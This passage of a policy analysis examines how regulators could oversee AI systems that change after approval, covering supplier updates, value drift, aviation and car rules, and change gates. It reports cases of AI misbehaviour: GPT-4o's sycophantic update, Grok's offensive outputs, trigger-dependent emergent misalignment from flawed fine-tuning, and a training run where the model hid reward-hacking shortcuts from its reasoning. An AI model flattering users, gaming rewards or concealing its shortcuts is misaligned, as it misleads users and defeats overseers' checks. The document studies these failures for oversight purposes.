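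A plan could instead allow any new model version that passes a set of agreed tests. Innolitics has described such plans as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The tests would have to be much broader than those for ordinary retraining. A maker that retrains its own model on newer records has some idea of what might go wrong, whereas a supplier's update could affect anything the chatbot does.

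### What a maker can do, and what it costs

Innolitics advises makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes now. Hall Render adds audit rights, incident response and contingency plans to the list of things to settle with a supplier. Each option has a price:

| Option | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ("pinned") version | The device stays on the model the maker tested | Misses the supplier's fixes; ends when the supplier retires the version |
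| Contractual notice | Time to test before the switch | A small maker may have little bargaining power; notice alone doesn't postpone the change |
| Full re-test after each change | Direct evidence about the finished device | Clinicians' time; the test set becomes less reliable with reuse |
| Automatic test every night | Can catch unannounced changes | False alarms; patients may already have used the new version |
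| The maker's own copy of a downloadable model | The maker decides when the model changes | The maker has to run, secure and repair it; fewer models to choose from |

Re-testing can take a lot of clinicians' time. If a full test has 1,000 conversations and each takes ten minutes to grade, every round takes about 167 hours. The FDA seems open to using a language model as the grader, provided it is independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. But if the maker also rents the grader, the grader's supplier can update it, which could change the chatbot's score even if the chatbot has stayed the same. The maker could check for this by having the grader regrade some conversations that clinicians have already graded.

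Innolitics proposed nightly tests to the FDA in 2024 to detect when a supplier changes a model without notice. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about 18 times a year even if the supplier never changed the model. Lowering the rate to about 0.3% would cut that to about one false alarm a year, but the test would miss more small changes unless the device maker added more test cases.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file". The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, training data sources and known failures, and a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. The FDA already has such files for other components. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared them to an arrangement in which a manufacturer of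 drug capsules gives the recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company.

A master file would help the FDA's reviewers more than the device maker, which would still have to prove that its device is safe. The file would also go out of date with the next model update unless the model's developer revised it. Developers may not do so, given what the FDA calls their "limited incentive to disclose". A commitment to announce updates would probably be the most useful part of the file for device makers, but only if it gave them enough time to act.

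### Who should be responsible?

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Groups representing health-care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive when the choice is between a device maker and a hospital, but less so when the maker rents its model, because the maker then depends on a supplier much as the hospital depends on the maker.

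The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience don't always do so. She welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring.

Device makers have generally resisted new monitoring duties. Healthcare Dive reported that in an earlier consultation, their trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide strong checks and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed had also argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. But existing quality rules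 do little to solve the supplier problem. Lenz notes that they require a device to be verified again when the maker changes the design, and a model can change without the maker doing anything.

Some patients worry more about software outside the FDA's reach. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. If the FDA regulated medical chatbots strictly but left general ones alone, some companies might avoid making medical claims. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care already stay just outside what the FDA regulates.

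### Legal doubts and the UK

Lenz thinks the FDA could fit the proposed tests before sale into its existing processes but may need new powers for some of the monitoring. If so, until it has those powers, the agency would take a risk by accepting weaker evidence at authorisation in exchange for monitoring, because it might not be able to enforce that monitoring.

The competency approach has also led some legal experts to question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and to foresee confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a chatbot that passes something like a medical exam and then treats patients by itself could seem to fall under both.

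The UK's MHRA is working on the same problem. FDA and MHRA officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. A shared approach to supplier updates would be useful, because one update can change devices in both countries on the same day. In early November, Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, described the American policy as one the FDA still planned to develop.

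## Could these rules catch a change in a system's values?

These rules would probably catch a change in a system's values only if the change were sudden and obvious, or if somebody already had a test for it. Advance approval suits changes that a maker can describe and measure beforehand, but value drift, a change in the priorities that a system's behaviour expresses, is often a side effect of something else the maker was trying to do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to addressing the problem because it covers a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, but it leaves much of the judgement to providers.

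### What approval in advance depends on

A regulator can approve a change before it happens only if the maker can name the change, set a measurable criterion for accepting the result, run a trustworthy test, compare the result with a fixed baseline, and still stop the release at some point. Yearly retraining of a sepsis alarm can meet all five conditions, but each is somewhat difficult to meet when the change is a drift in the system's values.

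A maker can easily name a deliberate change in a model's character, but it won't list a side effect it doesn't expect. It could instead list the cause, such as training on users' ratings, and promise to test for side effects. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the maker does this by retraining to cut false alarms and checking that sensitivity hasn't fallen. But an alarm can only sound or stay silent, so it can go wrong in few ways. An assistant that writes letters, gives medical advice and runs software can start to behave badly in ways that nobody has thought to test for.

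Acceptance criteria are also harder to set for values than for sensitivity. Higher sensitivity is better, other things being equal, so a non-inferiority margin only has to limit losses. For many values, neither an increase nor a decrease is always better. An assistant that refuses more requests than before may have become safer or merely less useful. A criterion for refusals therefore needs an upper and a lower limit, and someone has to decide how far apart they should be. For the worst conduct, such as encouraging violence, an upper limit is enough.

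Tests are also less trustworthy for a chatbot than for an alarm. An alarm processes a patient's record the same way whether it comes from a test set or a ward, but a chatbot may behave differently in tests if the questions differ from everyday requests in subject, wording or format.

The baseline could be an earlier version, which would show whether behaviour has changed, or a written standard, which would show whether it is acceptable. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), the AI Act's conformity assessment sets a baseline for high-risk systems, consisting of the intended purpose and the requirements for working properly. A general-purpose chatbot normally has no such assessment.

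Ferrario describes hospital software that sorts arriving patients into high and low priority. An outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the software overnight for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes the explanations it produces. The hospital's engineers make further changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists this is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, its list of commitments (such as accuracy, fairness and transparency) and the degree to which it meets them. By this criterion, the software would count as a different system unless the provider had planned for the changes.

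This criterion covers more of what people care about than accuracy does. However, Ferrario would combine the commitments into one overall level, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of fairness.

Finally, an ordinary update has a release date, so the maker can hold it back. With stored memory or continuous learning, each small change can take effect as soon as the software makes it, so the maker can only undo it afterwards.

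### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. For this sort of reason, the FDA asks makers to assess the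 combined effect of the changes they plan.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, although the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company sided with the users over the experts and released the update.

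By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had kept the previous version as a baseline and had a chance to stop the release, but it had no criterion for flattery. The A/B test was misleading because it measured how much users liked the model, and a flattering model is likely to score well on that.

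OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is qualitative. This is sensible, but a regulator would find it hard to make an expert's unease a criterion in a pre-approved plan.

### The Grok incidents

On 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to direct a specific response on a political topic, Gizmodo reported. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to innocuous questions. xAI said that the edit had bypassed its review process and violated its "internal policies and core values", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company promised to publish its prompts, tighten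 the review and have staff watch for problems around the clock.

Less than eight weeks later, on the night of 7 July, an update to other code brought back old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's finding that the instructions had steered Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to be engaging.

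The change may also have been partly deliberate. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not include that line among those it blamed.

Changes to instructions should be among the easiest to control, because a company can store every version of a prompt, compare any two line by line and restore an old one in minutes. Yet xAI failed to stop two such changes to Grok. The May edit bypassed the review, and the July instructions arrived through an update to different code. Apparently no one treated that update as a change to Grok's behaviour.

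European officials responded under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission was in touch with X two days after the July posts, according to Euronews (2025). Swindle (2025) reported in *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* that the Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting the following week. According to IT-Online, it made a formal request for information on 19 September, ten weeks after the posts.

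In November the Commission was in touch with X again (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*). It opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026. By then the most urgent problem had changed, because people had been using Grok extensively to make nude images of women and children (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

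### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then repeatedly asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm.

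The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time. The original model never did. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate rose to about 50%. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

Models trained on secure code did not show this change. Models trained on the same flawed code also did not show it on these questions if the user in the training examples had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as the code.

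This case is difficult for a regulator because the model would have passed a test of the planned task. It wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers intended.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, although it tended to be worse in larger models. In most cases, stopping the training early prevented it and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be a simple fix, because the model they tracked kept getting better at the task after misalignment began to appear. Both findings can be right, since early stopping can still work if a maker accepts some loss of performance. But the maker can only stop in time if its tests show the misalignment.

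In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed how such tests can fail. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, then asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to answer in a Python code template.

| Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With the code template, 20% insecure training data | With the code template, 90% insecure training data |
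|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% in every mix | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% in every mix | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness matched the original model's.

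More training may not fully repair the damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation after the insecure code, and the models could still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" version of the flawed code became misaligned when questions resembled its training prompts. The original study had used that version as a control and found no apparent misalignment.

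Inspecting the data may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences that a misaligned model produced. This happened even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A plan that allows retraining on "data of the same kind" could therefore admit harmful data that appears safe.

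These experiments used deliberately bad data and models that are now old. They show that a pass on standard questions can be wrong, but not how often this happens with commercial updates.

### Which duties would have applied?

The table applies the EU and US rules to these cases. It is analysis, not a legal ruling. The entries for the fine-tuning experiments are based on a hypothetical company fine-tuning a product in the same way.

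| Case | Rules at the time | The same events under current rules | When a duty would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes flattering | No AI-specific duty to assess or report the update | EU: new risk assessment if the change in propensities is material. California: new report if the developer's framework calls the update substantial | Before release if the developer recognised the change; otherwise once monitoring revealed it |
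| Grok's instructions change | EU: platform duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. US: no AI-specific duty | EU: platform duties, plus reassessment if the prompt undermines the model's case for safety. California: depends on the framework | In practice, after the posts appeared |
| A customer fine-tunes a rented model and it misbehaves broadly | None for the research itself | EU: the customer is unlikely to become the model's provider, since it uses far less than a third of the original compute. FDA: new filing for a medical device if the change could significantly affect safety and no plan covers it | Before release if the customer notices; otherwise after a complaint or injury |

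From December 2027, a customer that fine-tunes the model inside an EU high-risk system may also need a new conformity assessment. If the first assessment listed yearly fine-tuning, the exemption for planned changes might apply even if nobody foresaw its effect on the system.

Even an identical update to GPT-4o today might not trigger the EU's model duties, because older models have until 2027 to comply. The provider of a newer model could reasonably decide that flattery didn't undermine its case on systemic risk.

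### When the measure improves and the conduct doesn't

Even if a developer writes a criterion for honest conduct, training the model to meet it can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes one such case, in a small training run separate from any production model. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means getting the reward without properly doing the task, but the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

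Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

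If the signs in the solutions correspond to real shortcuts, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to about 126 by the end. Someone reading the model's reasoning would have found 89 of the original 100 but only 80 of the 126, and could have reported a 10% drop when shortcuts had increased by about a quarter.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but reusing test data causes the same problem, because a good score is weaker evidence once a developer has trained towards the measure.

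Training a model to stay close to its baseline doesn't necessarily stop it from learning to cheat, and can make the cheating harder to see. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested a common penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its starting version. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning made it look as if it was really trying to solve the problem. The penalty did reduce misalignment on other tests.

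### Could a test of values set the pass mark?

These rules could catch a change in a particular trait. OpenAI could require that a new version agree with users' false statements no more often than the old one, within a margin, and test this on thousands of conversations. Such a test might well have stopped the April update. It is much harder to show that a model's values in general have not changed.

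Suppose a test used the eight questions on emergent misalignment, sampled 100 answers to each, and allowed up to 1% misaligned answers. The GPT-4o models trained on mixed data would pass, even though some of them misbehaved more than 20% of the time with the code template. Even finding no misaligned answers out of 800 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate on such questions is below about 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, ChatGPT would have given two million misaligned answers a week if each of its 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had asked one such question a week.

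A single average also depends heavily on the choice of questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour on some questions peaked at a middling share of insecure code and then declined, a pattern hidden in the overall average.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, separates emergent misalignment into parts. A developer could then set a limit for each part, so that an improvement in one couldn't offset a decline in another. Running more tests produces more false alarms, unless each test is made less sensitive. If a developer tests 50 traits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged model will fail at least one test about 92% of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

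Another approach measures the model's internal activity. Researchers have found "persona vectors", patterns of activity linked to character traits. Adding or subtracting these vectors can change how much emergent misalignment a model shows. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) monitors traits during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards.

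Methods that monitor a model's internal activity are promising because they could warn a developer before bad answers appear, and they don't rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. But a customer that rents a model usually can't see this activity. A developer that can see it would still have to work out how much a reading can change before the model's behavior gets worse.

For now, tests of values are more useful for delaying a release than for approving one. If a system does badly on a test for flattery, the developer has good reason to investigate, but a good result is little evidence about its other traits or about flattery in other settings.

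### How much do the existing duties cover?

Defenders of the current rules can point out that the rules don't need a theory of values. If a system injures someone or discriminates unlawfully, the authorities can act whether the cause was a bad sensor or a change in priorities. The AI Act also lets them act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. Rollback works too. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o within four days, and xAI disabled Grok after 16 hours, both without a regulator's order.

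Limits on purpose also make a change in values easier to catch in narrow systems. A sepsis alarm only raises alerts, so a shift in its priorities has to show up as more missed cases or more false alarms, and the maker already measures both. The same is partly true of a hiring tool, whose provider can compare shortlisting rates between groups.

One could also doubt that drift is a special problem. Nannini and colleagues call a system that modifies its own goals without outside intervention "the domain of science fiction". In both the GPT-4o and Grok cases, people had changed the training or the instructions, so ordinary change control, done well, could have caught the problem.

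The main weakness of this defence is that it relies on cases people noticed. GPT-4o changed over two days in front of hundreds of millions of users, and Grok posts in public. If GPT-4o had become just as flattering gradually over a year, no user would have had a clear "before" and "after" to compare. An agent that handles invoices inside one company has far fewer people watching it.

Reports of harm are little help with slow change. Someone who quits a job after months of flattering advice from an AI system will probably never suspect an update. Rollback is also less useful than it is after a sudden failure, when the previous version is the obvious one to restore. If the system has declined slowly, the previous version is only slightly better than the current one, and the developer has to work out how far back to go.

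Concealed change is worse because monitoring can miss it altogether. The models in the Dubiński experiments would have passed the standard tests every month. A provider would have found the problem only if its tests included the kind of prompt that triggered it, or if a customer sent one.

The existing duties seem adequate for catching value drift in narrow systems whose outputs the provider can check. For general-purpose models, they will probably catch obvious failures only after they happen and miss subtle ones, whose frequency is unknown.

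### Who should choose the baseline?

Some changes in values are improvements. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it changed ChatGPT's priorities again, this time for the better. If regulators had approved the flattering version, a rule against any change in values would have prohibited OpenAI from withdrawing it.

To tell correction from drift, a regulator could ask whether someone with authority decided on the change, whether the company disclosed it, and whether it fits a published standard. The April update fails the third test, because the Model Spec discourages flattery. The May edit to Grok fails the first. But xAI's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims seems to have been authorised and public, so it would pass the first two. Checking procedure can show whether a company decided on a change, but somebody still has to choose the standard for judging whether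 the decision was good.

Developers are the obvious candidates to write such standards, since they know their models best and already do so. But they also profit when people enjoy using the product, so they have a reason to tolerate some flattery. And OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Letting users choose would respect their different preferences, but users' ratings helped cause the April failure.

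A business that deploys a model can set priorities for its own task, such as how generous a shop's refund agent should be, but it has no particular right to decide how the model should treat people outside that task.

Governments have the best claim to set minimum standards, such as bans on discrimination. But a government that wrote the whole baseline would gain great influence over how chatbots answer political questions, and the baseline could change with every election. Baselines can also differ widely depending on who chooses them. In the Grok affair, xAI judged Grok against the chatbot's own "core values", while a Commission spokesperson, quoted by Foo, said its output went against "Europe's fundamental rights and values".

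Dividing the job of setting the standard is probably the most workable arrangement. The law would set the minimum, the developer would publish the rest, and the deployer would add rules for its own task. A regulator could then check a model against its developer's published standard without having to write it. This only works if the developer can't quietly rewrite the standard to match the changed model, much as a device maker usually can't lower a missed target without going back to the FDA.

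## What other ways of regulating changing systems are there?

Regulators could forbid systems from learning while in use, certify a company's update process, or oversee the whole setting in which a system is used. They could also let a system change only in its outer layer, set ongoing limits on harm, or rely on outside evaluators who work inside the developer. Aviation and vehicle regulators already use the first two approaches. The others are mostly proposals or recent experiments, and several work only for narrow tasks with right and wrong answers.

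### Aviation: learn first, then freeze

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU. Its March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes "online learning", another name for continuous learning. A maker can still retrain a model on the ground, but the new version is a change to a certified design, and major changes normally need EASA's approval.

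EASA also limits what a frozen model may be used for. Aviation engineers grade software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it wouldn't affect safety. EASA said it would not at first accept models that learn from labelled examples in grades A or B. It would accept models that find patterns in unlabelled data only in grade D, because the methods for proving that they work are less mature.

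Freezing the model has practical advantages. Every aircraft with the same version has the same model, and investigators can rerun it after an accident. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

The drawback is that a model can't learn from its own flights, and strict certification also keeps out some models that learn beforehand. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos argue that existing rules provide no adequate way to show that a model trained by reinforcement learning complies, so there is no legal framework for using one safely in air transport. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" that may run with no human present. A model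 can learn by trial and error in a simulator and stay fixed afterwards, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean allowing models to learn in flight. EASA's announcement doesn't mention continuous learning.

None of this guidance is binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications, which it described as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover learning from labelled and unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning and generative models will be covered later, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to each part of aviation.

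The world around a model can change even if the model is banned from learning. EASA deals with this by requiring the maker to define an "operational design domain", the conditions the model has to handle. For a runway warning, these conditions might include runway lengths, weather and aircraft weights. The maker uses the list to choose training data and later to check whether real flights still match it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities also ask applicants how they will detect drift and unexpected behaviour in service.

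Nobody could write such a list for everything people ask a chatbot. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the June draft, EASA considers that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The same post reports that the draft allows some use of ready-made language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be.

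### Cars: certifying the update process

Carmakers send out software updates too often for a regulator to test every one. UN Regulation No. 156 therefore requires each manufacturer to have a "software update management system", a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. An approval authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Countries adopted the regulation in 2020, and the EU has since made it mandatory for new cars.

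Suppose a manufacturer wants to change how sharply a car steers to stay in its lane:

1. It identifies the old and new software, the cars that will get the update and any other systems that depend on it.
2. It assesses whether the update affects anything the authority approved, and whether it adds a function the car didn't have at approval.
3. Steering has its own UN regulation, so if the change affects that approval, the manufacturer has to apply to extend it. The approved software then gets a new identification number, which an inspector can read from the car.
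4. The manufacturer tells the owner about the update. If an update over the air fails halfway, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or reach a safe state.

An update to the music player would normally stop at the second step, so the manufacturer could release it without asking anyone for permission. The certificate thus supplements the car's approval rather than replacing it. In return, manufacturers undergo audits and keep records that link every software version to the vehicles that have it.

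The identification number would be useful for AI products, where the prompts or the underlying model often change while the version label stays the same. The rule on failed updates is also firmer than the FDA's guidance, in which the agency only asks device makers whether they will be able to undo an update. But the rule covers updates that fail to install, so it doesn't address an update that installs correctly and makes the car drive worse.

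A company can follow good procedures and still release a bad update. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, after running its usual tests and consulting its expert testers. An auditor could have confirmed that every step took place, but would have found the gap only by knowing to ask about flattery.

### Why the FDA gave up on certifying companies

The FDA once hoped to rely much more on a company's record. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, for a pilot called the Software Precertification Program, or Pre-Cert. The agency would assess a company on factors such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. A certified company could then sell lower-risk medical software without prior review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In exchange, the company would share data on how its software performed in use.

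The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and gave mainly legal reasons in its final report. It had no power to replace the ordinary routes to market, so it had to test the idea on devices going through the De Novo route, and few were suitable. It also couldn't make the companies provide more information than existing law required. It concluded that this kind of approach would need new legislation. In 2018, three US senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had questioned the FDA's legal authority for the pilot.

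The pilot therefore never established whether companies with good procedures make safer software. Even if they do on average, an excellent company can still build a bad device, and that may be the one a patient uses. Three months later, Congress took a narrower approach and authorised predetermined change control plans for individual devices.

### Overseeing the whole setting

Babic, Gerke and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that locking an algorithm gives less protection than it seems to. A locked sepsis alarm, like an adaptive one, can get worse when the patients change, so a regulator that concentrates on approving software changes may have the wrong focus. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to put more effort into continuous monitoring for covariate shift, concept drift and *instability*, where an algorithm treats very similar patients differently.

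Instability is the easiest of these to test because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. A hospital could copy a patient's record, change the temperature by a tenth of a degree and see whether the risk score jumps, although a stable score can still be wrong.

The same four researchers went further in a 2020 article on the need for a "system view". They argued that regulators should assess medical AI together with the people and organisation around it, because its effect depends on factors such as staff training, workflow and incentives.

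Suppose two hospitals install the same update to their sepsis software, which detects more cases but also raises more false alarms. At the first, a dedicated nurse checks each alert before calling the ward. At the second, alerts go straight to a busy doctor's screen, and after a few weeks the doctor starts dismissing them. The update helps patients at the first hospital and may harm them at the second, though a test of the software would give the same result for both.

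The system view describes persuasively how harm happens, but it would be demanding to regulate by. The FDA regulates products and generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states. To apply a system view fully, the FDA would need data from every hospital and might have to treat a cut in night staff as a change to the device. It would also be harder to assign responsibility, because a maker could blame the hospital's workflow and the hospital could blame the maker's update. Gerke and colleagues acknowledged that the shift would be a serious challenge for agencies used to regulating products.

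A more modest version would have the maker state the staffing and training its device needs, test the device with real users under those conditions, and retest after updates that change the number or type of alerts.

### A fixed core with a changeable outer layer

An AI agent consists of a model and an outer layer of instructions, tools and rules for combining them, often called the *harness*. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes that a lender's agents should be able to rewrite only the harness, while the model stays fixed. A reviewer can read a change to the instructions line by line, unlike a change to billions of model weights, and can test it and undo it by restoring the old text.

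The October 2026 study simulates a compliance check at a lender. The check flags a case if the person has an ownership stake of at least 25% and their name matches, for example, a formal designation or bad press. Then the supervisor reinterprets the rule. In one version, the rule counts the *effective* stake, so someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another has a 20% stake in the second. The old check now raises too many false alarms, and software proposes fixes.

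Before any change takes effect, an automatic gate runs it on past cases, relabelled under the new interpretation. The change has to pass two tests:

- it must clearly reduce the kind of error that prompted it;
- it may turn no more than 0.5% of the answers that are now correct into wrong ones.

For the first test, let n be the number of cases where that kind of error is possible. Let b be the number of errors the change fixes and c the number it adds. The change passes if

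(b − c)/n − 1.96 × √[(b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³] > 0

The square root is the standard error, so the whole plausible range for the improvement has to lie above zero. In one run, the gate handled these two proposals:

| Proposed change | False alarms | Correct answers that turn wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop counting formal designations as matches | Down 6.2 points (287 fixed, 4 added) | 864 of 6,696 (12.9%) | Rejected |
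| Check the effective stake | Down 26.3 points | 21 of 6,696 (0.3%) | Admitted |

The first proposal reduced false alarms by clearing people the lender was supposed to flag, so it would have looked like a success to anyone who counted only false alarms.

Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of them increased errors on a separate half of the past cases. Akhtyamov also ran the system with a weaker check, which accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. This check admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. Staff in the simulation reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases, so their reviews exposed nearly all the false alarms but few of the misses. The system cut the false alarms by flagging fewer cases. In one group of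 runs, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, compared with 1.8% with the gate.

The gate depends on people to supply the right answers. When the past cases kept their old labels, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. Someone must first write the supervisor's new interpretation as a precise rule, and if they get it wrong, the system will adapt to the mistake. The gate can also be too strict. In the hardest setting, it rejected the correct change 24 times, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. Doubling the tolerance to 1% fixed this without accepting a harmful change.

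These results come from conditions far from those of a working bank. The simulation used a fixed rule with random errors in place of a language model agent, and the proposals came from a predetermined list that contained the right repair. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the check for harmful changes was weak because both halves of the past cases came from the same source. The design also does not stop a supplier from changing a rented model that the harness relies on.

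The gate may also allow bio-creep because it compares each change only with the version in use. With the case numbers from the run in the table, a change that fixed four false alarms but added 33 misses would pass both tests. Many such changes could gradually weaken the check unless the gate also compared each one with earlier versions.

Akhtyamov argues that a provider could describe the permitted edits and the gate that tests them in its first assessment under the AI Act, so that later changes count as pre-determined. That seems plausible for a lender's compliance check. But a system's values can change even when its model stays the same. Both Grok incidents in 2025 came from changed instructions, which this design allows, and a gate would have caught them only if it had tested for that kind of conduct.

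### Running limits on risk and regret

A regulator could also set limits that a system must stay within as long as it is in use, however it changes. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes three such limits for medical AI, using measures from finance and learning theory.

**Calibration error** is the average gap between the risk a model predicts and the true risk, measured repeatedly over time. If a sepsis alarm predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients and 32 of them develop it, the gap for that group is about 12 percentage points. An alarm's percentages can become badly wrong even while it ranks patients as well as before.

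**Conditional value-at-risk** is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. It matters when a system does well for most patients and fails badly for a few.

**Cumulative regret** adds up how much worse each decision turned out than the best one in hindsight:

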